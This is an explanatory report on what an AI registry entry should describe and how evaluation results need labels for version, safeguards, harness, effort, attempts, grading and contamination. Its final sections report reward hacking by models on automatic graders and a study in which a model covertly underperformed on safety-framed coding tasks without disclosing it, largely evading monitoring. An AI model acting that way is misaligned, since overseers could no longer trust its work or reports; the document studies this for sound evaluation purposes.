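A list sorted by epsilon would put VaultGemma ahead of Microsoft's system for suggesting replies to messages, which has ε = 4. Microsoft's description of that system doesn't state a privacy unit. According to Desfontaines, however, another Microsoft post suggests that ε = 4 is a company standard covering everything a user contributes over six months. If that standard applies here, Microsoft's system probably protects a person better than VaultGemma does, despite its larger epsilon.

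### What formulas can convert

The conversions in these examples need different information, and most give an upper limit, but the group privacy conversion is exact in some simple cases. If a publisher adds Laplace noise, the standard kind for pure differential privacy, to a single count, a person who contributes k to the count has a worst-case loss of exactly kε.

| Difference between entries | Conversion | Information needed | Result |
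|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the unit | Multiply ε by k | How many units a person contributes | Exact for simple counts, otherwise a limit |
| Period or number of queries | Add the epsilons or use a tighter theorem | Reset period, number of queries, number of analysts | Usually a limit |
| Local or central model | Amplification formula, from local to central | Number of reports, and whether the server combines them faithfully | A limit |
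| Neighbouring datasets | Double ε, from add-or-remove to replace-one | The definition behind each value | A limit, with no general way back |
| Zero-concentrated variant | Formula from ρ to ε and δ | ρ and a common δ | A limit that depends on the formula |

Experts can get these conversions wrong. A project to share household electricity meter data used a random sample of about 12.4% of it, which strengthens the guarantee. Its paper multiplied the original epsilon of 6.8 by 0.124 and reported 0.843. That shortcut is nearly right when epsilon is small, but here Desfontaines used the correct formula, ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)), and got 4.72. Even this assumes a simpler kind of sampling than the paper describes, and otherwise the value might be the full 6.8. Nobody could have found the mistake from the converted number alone, so a registry should keep the original value and the method beside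 any conversion.

Other differences are matters of fact or judgement. A reader can't calculate whether a publisher's "user" is a device, an account or a household. Even if the entry defines it as a device, the publisher may not know how many devices each person has. In the newest Wikipedia release, for example, a "user-day" covers one device for one day because Wikimedia deliberately doesn't track its readers. Somebody who clears their cookies can count as a new device.

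Some systems have no complete published epsilon to convert. LinkedIn's process for producing statistics on the skills employers want includes a preparatory step without differential privacy, so Desfontaines concludes that an exact guarantee is impossible. He also notes that Google used additional privacy budget to prepare the data for two of its releases and didn't publish the amount.

The sensitivity of the data is a matter of judgement. An epsilon of 1 puts the same limit on what an observer can learn about somebody's favourite emoji as about their diagnosis, but leaking the diagnosis could do far more harm. Dwork and colleagues add that the purpose matters, and that people may accept weaker protection for cancer research. A registry can record what kind of data a system uses and why, but it can't adjust epsilon to account for either.

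### Large epsilons and rankings

If two entries agree on everything in the table above and have the same small epsilon, their guarantees are comparable. Dwork and colleagues explain this with an imaginary world in which some people are "ghosts", who live like everybody else but have no records in any database. When epsilon is small, even an attacker who knows everything else about a person cannot work out whether that person is a ghost. The data can then reveal almost nothing that depends on the person's own record, whatever the algorithm is.

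A large epsilon doesn't hide whether a person's data was included, so protection depends on the details of the algorithm. Dwork and colleagues imagine a survey of how many people floss their teeth. One method adds noise to each person's answer and publishes the answers with names. Another counts the answers first and adds noise only to the total. At ε = 20, the first method could have about a two-in-a-billion chance of changing each answer, so it would publish practically everybody's true answer. The second could publish a total that is nearly always exact after rounding, which reveals little about anyone unless the attacker already knows all the other answers. Both methods have the same epsilon and the same unit, so converting units would not show the difference in protection.

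A large ε can leave the actual protection uncertain. LinkedIn's monthly ε of 34.9 allows an output to become about 10¹⁵ times more likely, so the formal limit rules out almost nothing. But Rogers and colleagues chose the noise with particular attacks in mind. In one of them, an analyst asks the same question every day for 30 days and averages the answers. If the data don't change, the analyst has about an 11% chance of recovering the true count after rounding. This is useful evidence about that attack, though a cleverer one might do better. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) similarly finds that the protection people actually get at the census's ε of 19.61 is "harder to know".

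Desfontaines warns readers not to use his list for broad comparisons of how well organisations protect privacy. Even for the listed projects, he considers the parameters a very small part of what matters. A reader would also need to know how the organisation collected the data, how sensitive they are, how long it keeps them and who can see them. Each entry also covers only one project, so a company could have an entry with a very low epsilon for its emoji statistics while selling its customers' location histories with no protection.

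## Deciding what one entry in an AI registry describes

Before the designers of an AI registry choose any other field, they have to decide what one entry describes. An epsilon normally describes the system it is listed with, because the publisher calculates it from the algorithm that produces the statistics. But an AI test result describes the system that was tested, which may differ from the one the public gets. For example, the developer might have tested an early version of the model, or the right version without its filters. The privacy unit doesn't settle what an entry describes, because it defines what a guarantee protects, not which system it applies to.

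### Five possible units

Suppose a company called Larch develops a family of models called Larch 3. It releases one version on 10 March and replaces it with a better one in June. Larch adds filters to block dangerous requests, and offers the model in a chat app and in a tool that businesses use to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). An insurer uses the tool to build an agent that handles claims. A registry entry could describe the model family, one version, the model with its filters, the chat app, the tool for building agents, or the insurer's agent.

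| One entry describes | Example | What becomes easy | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model family | Larch 3 | Finding a model by its everyday name | Differences between versions and sizes |
| A dated model version | Larch 3, 10 March | Matching a score to the model that earned it | Filters, tools and instructions that products add |
| A model with its safeguards | The March version with Larch's filters | Judging how well the system resists misuse | What the product allows the model to do, such as sending email |
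| A product | Larch's chat app | Looking up what people actually use | Changes of model behind the product's name |
| One customer's use | The insurer's claims agent | Judging the effect on particular people | Whether other customers' agents share a fault |

There is a good case for making each entry describe a dated model version, because developers run many of their tests on models, and one result could serve every product that uses the same version. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. They point out that this could simplify evaluation, because evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. But they also argue that the behaviour that matters for safety comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. A model that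 gives bad advice about a bank transfer in a chat window can make the transfer itself if a product connects it to the user's account.

A product is closer to what people use, but its name can stay the same while the system behind it changes. ChatGPT and Perplexity both appeared in 2022 and later gained the ability to carry out tasks. Adding the model's name doesn't always distinguish the versions. Willison (2025) noted that GPT-4o "got another update in ChatGPT", so the product and model names were the same before and after the change.

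Some products also use more than one model. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different providers, and HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, picks an OpenAI model automatically. Suppose a product sends a random 80% of its requests to a small model that completes 40% of tasks, and the rest to a large one that completes 70%. The product will complete 46% of tasks overall, but an entry that gave only the large model's score would show 70%.

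How much a product does without supervision can also vary. Staufer and colleagues use a scale from L1, where the user directs everything, to L5, where the user only watches. In their example, a product's ordinary chat is at L1 and its "deep research" mode is between L3 and L5. A test of the chat mode might miss most of what can go wrong in the deep research mode.

A separate entry for each customer's use would avoid some of these problems, but there could be thousands of entries, and it isn't clear who could fill them in. For example, Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built with Breeze as a joint product of HubSpot and the business that uses it. HubSpot would have trouble filling in the entry because it can't foresee every use, and so would the business, because it can't inspect the model.

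### When the tested system is not the deployed one

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, published its own result of about 10% for the released model, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*.

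The two tests differed in at least the computing power used, the questions asked and the model tested. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that the higher score came from settings that gave the model a great deal of computing power, according to Dataconomy (2025). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's explanation that one version of the test had 180 problems and the other 290. It also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease o3 on a different benchmark. The foundation said that the public o3 "is a different model", tuned for chat and other products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI confirmed that the company had optimised the released model more for speed and everyday use than the one it showed in December.

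The change in problem set probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, while 10% on 290 is 29. If the larger set included all 180 earlier problems, a system that still solved the same 45 would score about 16% even if it failed every new problem. The rest of the difference presumably came from the model, the computing power or the harness, but we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

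Dataconomy reports that, as Epoch noted, OpenAI's own published results included a lower score that matched Epoch's. A registry with a single entry for "o3" could therefore have listed both 25% and 10%, and both would have been correct. Readers would probably have taken them for conflicting scores for one system, although they came from two different systems.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a similar case from April 2025. On LMArena's Chatbot Arena website, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and LMArena turns the votes into ratings. Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes, reported a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was enough for second place. The version that anyone could download was different, and it came 32nd when LMArena added it to the ranking, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls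 behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation, which suits a test based on people's votes. The Decoder's *Meta’s Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that this version fell from second to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for things like the length and formatting of answers, so presentation seems to explain part of its success. Ranks can exaggerate differences, since many models may have nearly equal ratings, but anyone who chose Maverick for its second place would have downloaded a model that voters liked a good deal less.

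This case is useful to a registry designer because Meta had labelled the version, which appeared on the Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that nothing there indicated that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. LMArena made much the same complaint in a statement that Willison reproduces, saying Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and changed its policies as a result. Besides an accurate version name, readers needed to know whether they could get that version.

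In both cases the tested system did better than the one the public received. That is bad for a customer who relies on the score, but somebody worried about dangerous abilities might prefer it, because the test gives a cautious estimate. Testing an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) could instead underestimate the released model, since later training may add abilities.

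Filters can also greatly change the attack success rate. Suppose Larch's model helps with 40 of 50 dangerous requests when the filters are off, but the chat app helps with only 3 when they are on. The attack success rate is 80% for the model alone and 6% for the app. The 6% is a better guide to what an ordinary user could get from the app, while the 80% is a better guide to what a thief could get from a stolen copy of the model. Both belong in a registry, but an entry for the app that gave only the 80% would make the app look far more dangerous than it is.

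The index by Staufer and colleagues suggests that such mismatches were still common in early 2026. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The number is two in one of their case studies, perhaps because it is hard to tell a report on a product from a report on the model inside it. For most of the others, a reader would have to rely on tests of the underlying model, if there were any, and guess how much the product changes the results.

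### What existing public registers describe

The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in schools, by police forces or by companies to manage workers. Each entry describes a system with a trade name and an intended purpose. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists 13 items that the provider, meaning the company that develops or sells the system, must submit. They include contact details, a short description of the system's data and logic, its status (for example, on the market or recalled), the countries where it is available, any certificate and the instructions for use.

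The provider must also give any "additional unambiguous reference" for identifying and tracing the system. This could be a version number, but the annex doesn't require one. It also has no separate fields for the underlying model or test results, although the attached documents may contain some of this information. Larch could register a recruitment tool under one reference and replace the model inside it every few months. If one of those models had a serious fault, the authorities couldn't simply filter the database for the tools that used it. Providers must keep their entries up to date, but the annex doesn't require them to preserve old values, so a reader might be unable to find out what the tool was like when it was tested.

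These are reasonable choices for a database that mainly records who is responsible for a system and what it is for. One part of the design would also suit an AI registry. Public authorities that use a high-risk system submit their own record, which links to the provider's entry so that they don't have to describe the whole system again. The record also includes summaries of their assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

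The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the unit that each entry describes. They mainly affect systems in the listed high-risk areas that the provider considers exempt because they pose no significant risk. Providers still have to register these systems, but the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deletes two of the nine items they had to submit.

The database apparently has no entries yet. Henning (2026) reported in July, in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, that the Commission would not set it up until the second half of 2027. The duty to register still formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, so companies may already have a duty they can't carry out. According to the European Commission's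 *Frequently Asked Questions*, only certain authorities, not the public, will have access to the database's entries in some security-related areas, and systems for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity go into national databases instead.

Each of the 30 entries in the AI Agent Index describes one product, using 45 fields. Twelve of the products are chat applications, 13 are business platforms and five are agents that mainly operate a web browser or a device. The fields cover the product's models and tools, when it needs a user's approval, its safeguards, and any evaluations or outside tests. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also recorded each system's base model, tools and safeguards, but covered more systems in less depth.

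Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%). Some of these gaps may exist because they recorded only features of the agent, not those of the underlying model. This keeps readers from mistaking a model's test results for a product's, but it also leaves out results that might be useful.

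They also had to decide what counted as one product. If a company sold both a ready-made agent and a tool for building similar ones, they combined the two in a single entry and described the most capable agent that a user could easily set up, along with the default settings. This works well for showing the most a product can do. It would be risky in a registry of test results, because the capability score might come from the most powerful setup and the attack success rate from the default one. The entry would then describe an agent that perhaps no customer uses.

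### A recommended unit and its identity labels

Each entry should describe a single deployment, with one dated model version, one set of safeguards and tools, and one product surface, which is the form in which people get the system, such as a chat app, a programming interface or a file to download. Larch's chat app and its agent-building tool would therefore have separate entries. If a product switches between models, its entry should list all of them.

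The June version of Larch 3 would need new entries, as would a change to the filters, the tools or the standing instructions that Larch gives the model, but not a new price or a redesigned screen. The insurer's claims agent would normally come under the entry for the agent-building tool. If the insurer wanted its own entry, it could link to Larch's entry and describe only what it had added, much as public authorities will do in the EU database.

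Few published results would match this unit. If the registry accepted only safety tests of the exact system in use, at least 26 of the 30 agents in the index would probably have none. The registry should therefore also accept results from other versions and setups, but give each result its own identity labels, separate from those of the deployment. Larch could then test the March model once and link the result to both of its products. Here is how the labels would look for the two scores from 2025.

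| Identity label | o3, 25.2% on FrontierMath | Maverick, 1417 on the Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Prerelease o3 | Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental |
| Date | Announced 20 December 2024 | Announced April 2025 |
| Safeguards | Unknown | Unknown |
| Product surface | None (OpenAI's own test) | Chatbot Arena |
| Same as the deployed system? | No: OpenAI later optimised o3 for speed and everyday use | No: Meta tuned the tested version for conversation |

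The version should be the most specific name the developer uses. "Latest" is useless, because it refers to a different model after every update. For a model that people can download, the label could include a hash, a short code that is calculated from the model's file and changes if anyone alters the file. Some developers won't disclose an exact version, which makes dates more important. An entry should give the period when the deployment was in use, and each result should give the test date as well as the announcement date, as in the table. A reader can then at least check whether the product had a known update between those dates.

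The safeguards label should allow "as deployed", "partly off" with a list of what was missing, "off" and "unknown", because testers might remove only some safeguards. For example, they might switch off the filter for users' requests but keep the one for the model's answers, or remove both filters and still face a model that Larch has trained to refuse. The unknowns in the table matter little, since filters against dangerous requests should hardly affect a mathematics score. But an attack success rate would be almost impossible to interpret if the state of the safeguards were unknown.

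The product surface should include the mode if a product has several, such as ordinary chat and deep research. The surface also affects what "safeguards on" can mean. If a company offers its model as a download, the filters that run on its servers don't come with the file, so a test of its chat app is weak evidence of how the downloaded model responds to dangerous requests.

The last label, whether the tested system is the deployed one, needs a strict definition. "Yes" should mean that the two systems had the same model version, safeguards, tools and standing instructions. "No" should come with a list of the differences, because readers will draw different conclusions if the testers used a stronger model than if they removed the filters. "Unknown" has to be a separate answer. Staufer and colleagues make a similar distinction in their index, where "None found" means they found no public information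 and "None" means they confirmed something was absent.

The registry shouldn't rely on contributors alone to answer this question, since a developer with a flattering score has little reason to disclose that it came from another version. The registry's software could compare the result's labels with the deployment's and enter "no" whenever they differed, leaving the contributor to explain why. It would have entered "no" for Maverick because only one of the two names included the word "Experimental".

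## Labelling capability evaluation results

Identity labels show which system was tested, but not how. Two people can run the same version of a model on the same benchmark (a standard test) and get very different scores. Every Eval Ever, a public database that is the nearest existing thing to an AI registry, is meant to record the conditions that cause such differences. It launched in February 2026, according to *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* by the EvalEval Coalition, a community of researchers who work on AI testing.

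### Every Eval Ever

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, count 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in the database, with more than 200,000 results by early May. Each record covers one test run and has up to five blocks:

- The source block names whoever ran the test and gives their relationship to the model's developer. It also shows whether the contributor copied the result from a paper or leaderboard or took it from a test log.
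- The model block names the model and how the tester reached it, for example through a company's servers or on their own machine.
- The configuration block holds settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.
- The results block gives each score, its possible range and whether higher is better. A score of 0.31 would be good on a test for toxic language and poor on many programming tests.
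- An optional block holds the model's answer to each question.

One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* lists the accuracy of xAI's grok-2-1212 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, as 0.03846, or one in 26. An outside tester, Arcadia Impact, ran the test with version 0.3.87 of the Inspect AI software. If the run had 26 questions, the model got one right, and its true success rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 20%. Most people who saw "3.8%" would expect a narrower range. The schema has a field for the number of questions, but on average only 30% of records include that number.

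Contributors rarely need to enter records by hand, because converters translate the logs of three widely used test programs, HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, and volunteers have written more converters for particular leaderboards. The database also accepts records with most fields blank, because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. As a result, every record names its model, but only 23% give the temperature and 27% the service that ran the model, averaged with equal weight across the database's 31 formats. Among individual results, 98% lack the service.

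These details matter because supposedly identical tests can produce different scores. The language model LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because the harnesses differed. One harness might accept the letter that the model writes, while another compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the full text of each option. Every Eval Ever keeps both scores, each with its own details.

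Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 of HELM's tests and compared the answers with HELM's official records. On one test, the official answers from the Pythia model were blank and scored zero, but the rerun produced real answers that scored low but above zero, so the zero came from a fault in the original run. On another test, the same instructions selected different questions because the order of rows in the source data had changed. Both problems could be detected from the stored answers but not from the total score alone.

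A deployment registry could link to these records, but it couldn't simply copy the design, because the records describe test runs rather than systems in use. Products that switch between models are a particular problem. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a reviewer asks how to submit results for a system that routes requests to several models, and the reply says a later, more modular version will support this.

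### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website, built on Every Eval Ever, that warns readers about missing details. The website covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

The website traces each score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. For example, "GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced questions of MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The level used can change a ranking. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch AI's overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on the index's software benchmarks.

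A result passes the website's reproducibility check if its record includes the temperature and the maximum output length. For agent tests, the record must also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The check only confirms that these fields have values, and nobody reruns the test. Even so, 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric fail it. No agent test's record includes the evaluation plan or the limits.

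Developers' own results have the least complete records. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside party. The outside parties' records had 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' records had none. Some of the missing settings may be in developers' documents but not in the database. Others may not exist, since some developers don't let anyone set the temperature of their reasoning models. A registry should therefore accept "not applicable" as a value, separate from "unknown".

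The comparability check needs at least two reports of the same model, benchmark and metric. If their scores differ by more than 5%, the website shows a warning and lists the settings that differ. But 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have scores from only one party, so the website usually can't compare a developer's score with an outsider's. A result may therefore lack a warning only because there is no other score to compare it with.

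Reuel and colleagues found disagreement in 7.2% of the pairs and in 51.9% of the 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric. Both rates probably include some chance differences, because the 5% limit ignores the size of the test. If a model had an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs of the same system would differ by more than five percentage points over 40% of the time. With 10,000 questions, they would almost never differ by that much.

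### Harness and reasoning effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar video games without instructions, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% with the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore ranks first by best score, but Fable ranks first when both models use the standard harness.

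OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why a harness can affect scores so much. In July, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI wrote a version that kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, as its own products do. The score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

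The table below comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives results for the version before GPT-6.2. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Adapted harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
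| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The effort setting moves the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapted one. Harness and effort therefore need separate labels. No fixed number of points converts a score from one harness to the other, even for a single model, because the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. ARC Prize's headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% changes both settings, since the lower score used the standard harness at maximum effort and the higher one used the adapted harness at high effort.

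Effort level names are a poor guide to how much computing a test used. Maximum effort was the cheapest level with either harness, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves, and the "no effort" setting beat the "low effort" setting with the standard harness. A label should therefore give the tokens or money spent as well as the setting's name.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fairer. ARC Prize argues that a simple harness shared by all companies compares models like for like, and that a truly general AI should succeed with it. OpenAI recommends testing with its production settings, which are closer to real use. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but it is a good one for a registry of deployments. If a product keeps the model's reasoning between steps, a test that discards it measures a system that no customer has. The standard harness is still better for comparing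 models from different companies. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with a label on each, and a registry should do the same.

Published scores often appear without that label. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% without naming the harness, though Willison reports both scores and their costs. The harness can also come from someone other than the model's developer. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The two scores may cover different games, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 70-point gap.

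A more elaborate agent harness doesn't always help. Batzner and colleagues found that replacing the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark's own harness with Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. A label such as "advanced harness" would be useless here, so the registry needs the harness's name and version, the tools it gave the model, and what it kept in memory.

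### Success thresholds and attempts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts the model will succeed 80% of the time. Both horizons refer to the time people take to do the task, not the time the model spends working.

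tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. The threshold can also change a ranking. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 held the record at 50% with 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of o3's 1 hour 32 minutes. At 80%, however, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record with 20 minutes.

Both horizons come from one fitted curve. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

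P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons give a k of about 0.8. The curve then predicts a success rate of about 26% on eight-hour tasks, and a 95% horizon of about four minutes. A registry that recorded both horizons would let readers make this calculation for the reliability they need.

The result would be rough, particularly for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The four-minute figure lies in the 2-to-30-minute range, where METR's curve fits poorly.

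Long horizons are also uncertain because the original test had few very long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times add to the uncertainty because METR averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that including failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. This hardly affects the trend over time, but it would matter to anyone judging whether a system could do a full day's work.

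When GPT-5 has a 50% success rate on a group of tasks, a second or third try at a task it has failed often won't work. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore solved about 67% of these tasks at least once in six tries. With an independent 50% chance on every try, it would have solved 98%.

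It is hard to convert a score from one attempt budget to another, because the result depends on how the chance of success varies between tasks. Willison quotes a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" for GPT-6 Astra on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. If the four tries are independent, the one-try rate lies between about 70% and 99.2%. It is about 70% if every task has the same chance of success p, since 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.992. It is 99.2% if the model always solves 99.2% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

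Multiple tries help only if someone can recognise the successful one. A programmer with good automatic checks can discard three bad answers and keep the fourth, but a patient given four different explanations of a symptom can't tell which is right. The label should record how the tester chose the final answer as well as the number of tries. The number of tries allowed matters at least as much for attacks on a system, where one success can be enough.

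### What a percentage counts

Two percentages with the same name can have different denominators. In Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test, a model can answer a factual question or decline to. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at maximum effort, which means that it gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

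In the invented example below, two models each face 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 120 |
| Declined to answer | 40 | 480 |
| Hallucination rate | 60 of 100, or 60% | 120 of 600, or 20% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 6% | 12% |

Model A has three times Model B's hallucination rate but gives half as many wrong answers. The hallucination rate helps readers who want to know whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly, while the bottom row is closer to what users of a question-answering service would experience. If the registry stored the three counts, readers could calculate either percentage.

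Perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, has a similar problem because the model's total prediction error can be averaged over words or tokens. Batzner and colleagues show that the same total error gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Lower perplexity is better, so a careless reader could mistake this for a large difference between two models.

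The ARC-AGI-3 scores need a definition too. Humans can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, because players lose points for using more moves than a human baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also counts unfinished tasks as incorrect. This is sensible, but a run that crashed or ran out of money could make a model look weak unless the entry listed unfinished tasks separately.

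### Versions and contamination

A benchmark can keep its name while its contents change, as FrontierMath did when it grew from 180 problems to 290. In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of tasks with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) hadn't retested the models from before 2023, so it couldn't compare growth under the two versions over the whole period. It combined old scores for those models with new scores for later ones, and got the same doubling time as under the original version, 196 days.

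METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with version 1.1, and it has since changed the tasks again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Without a version label, a reader might divide 27 hours by GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and conclude that AI had improved twelvefold. The improvement is real and very large, but the ratio is not an exact measure of it because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

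Contamination happens when a model's training data include a test's questions or answers, so the model can score well from memory. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports top scores for ARC-AGI only on its semi-private and private questions, partly for this reason. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score as 7.8%, but with the same official harness the model scored 13.3% on the public games. The public games may just be easier, so the gap doesn't prove contamination. The 38.3% from OpenAI's own harness should be compared with the 13.3% rather than the 7.8%, because it was also scored on the public games.

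It is hard for an outsider to prove that a model was not trained on a test question. A registry can more easily record when the questions became public, when the model's training data end, and who has had access to the private questions. Testing a model on a company's servers sends the questions to that company, so a private test can become less private each time somebody uses it.

### Graders and task framing

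Many benchmarks use software to mark answers, for example by running a program and checking its output. People may apply a higher standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The tasks also differ, so grading can't be the whole explanation for this difference. But METR also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

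The 27-hour horizon needs a similar qualification. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its researchers considered none of them useful. An entry that gave only the horizon might lead an employer to expect the same ability on work that needs judgement.

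Automatic graders can also give scores that are too high, for example when a model finds a way to pass the test without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs and rescores them where necessary. A grader label should show whether anyone looked for reward hacking, because two testers could give the same answers different scores if only one of them did.

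The stated purpose of a task can change the result even if the task and the grader stay the same. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, with instructions that presented the work as either AI capabilities research or safety research. The model completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities framing and about 10% under the safety framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored essentially the same under both.

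Someone who tested GPT-6 Astra's coding only with the safety framing would therefore miss more than a third of the ability it showed with the other framing. They might not notice, because the model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work and OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to detect it. The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the tasks, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. OpenAI adds that the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitors. An open refusal would also have been much easier to record, as a declined task.

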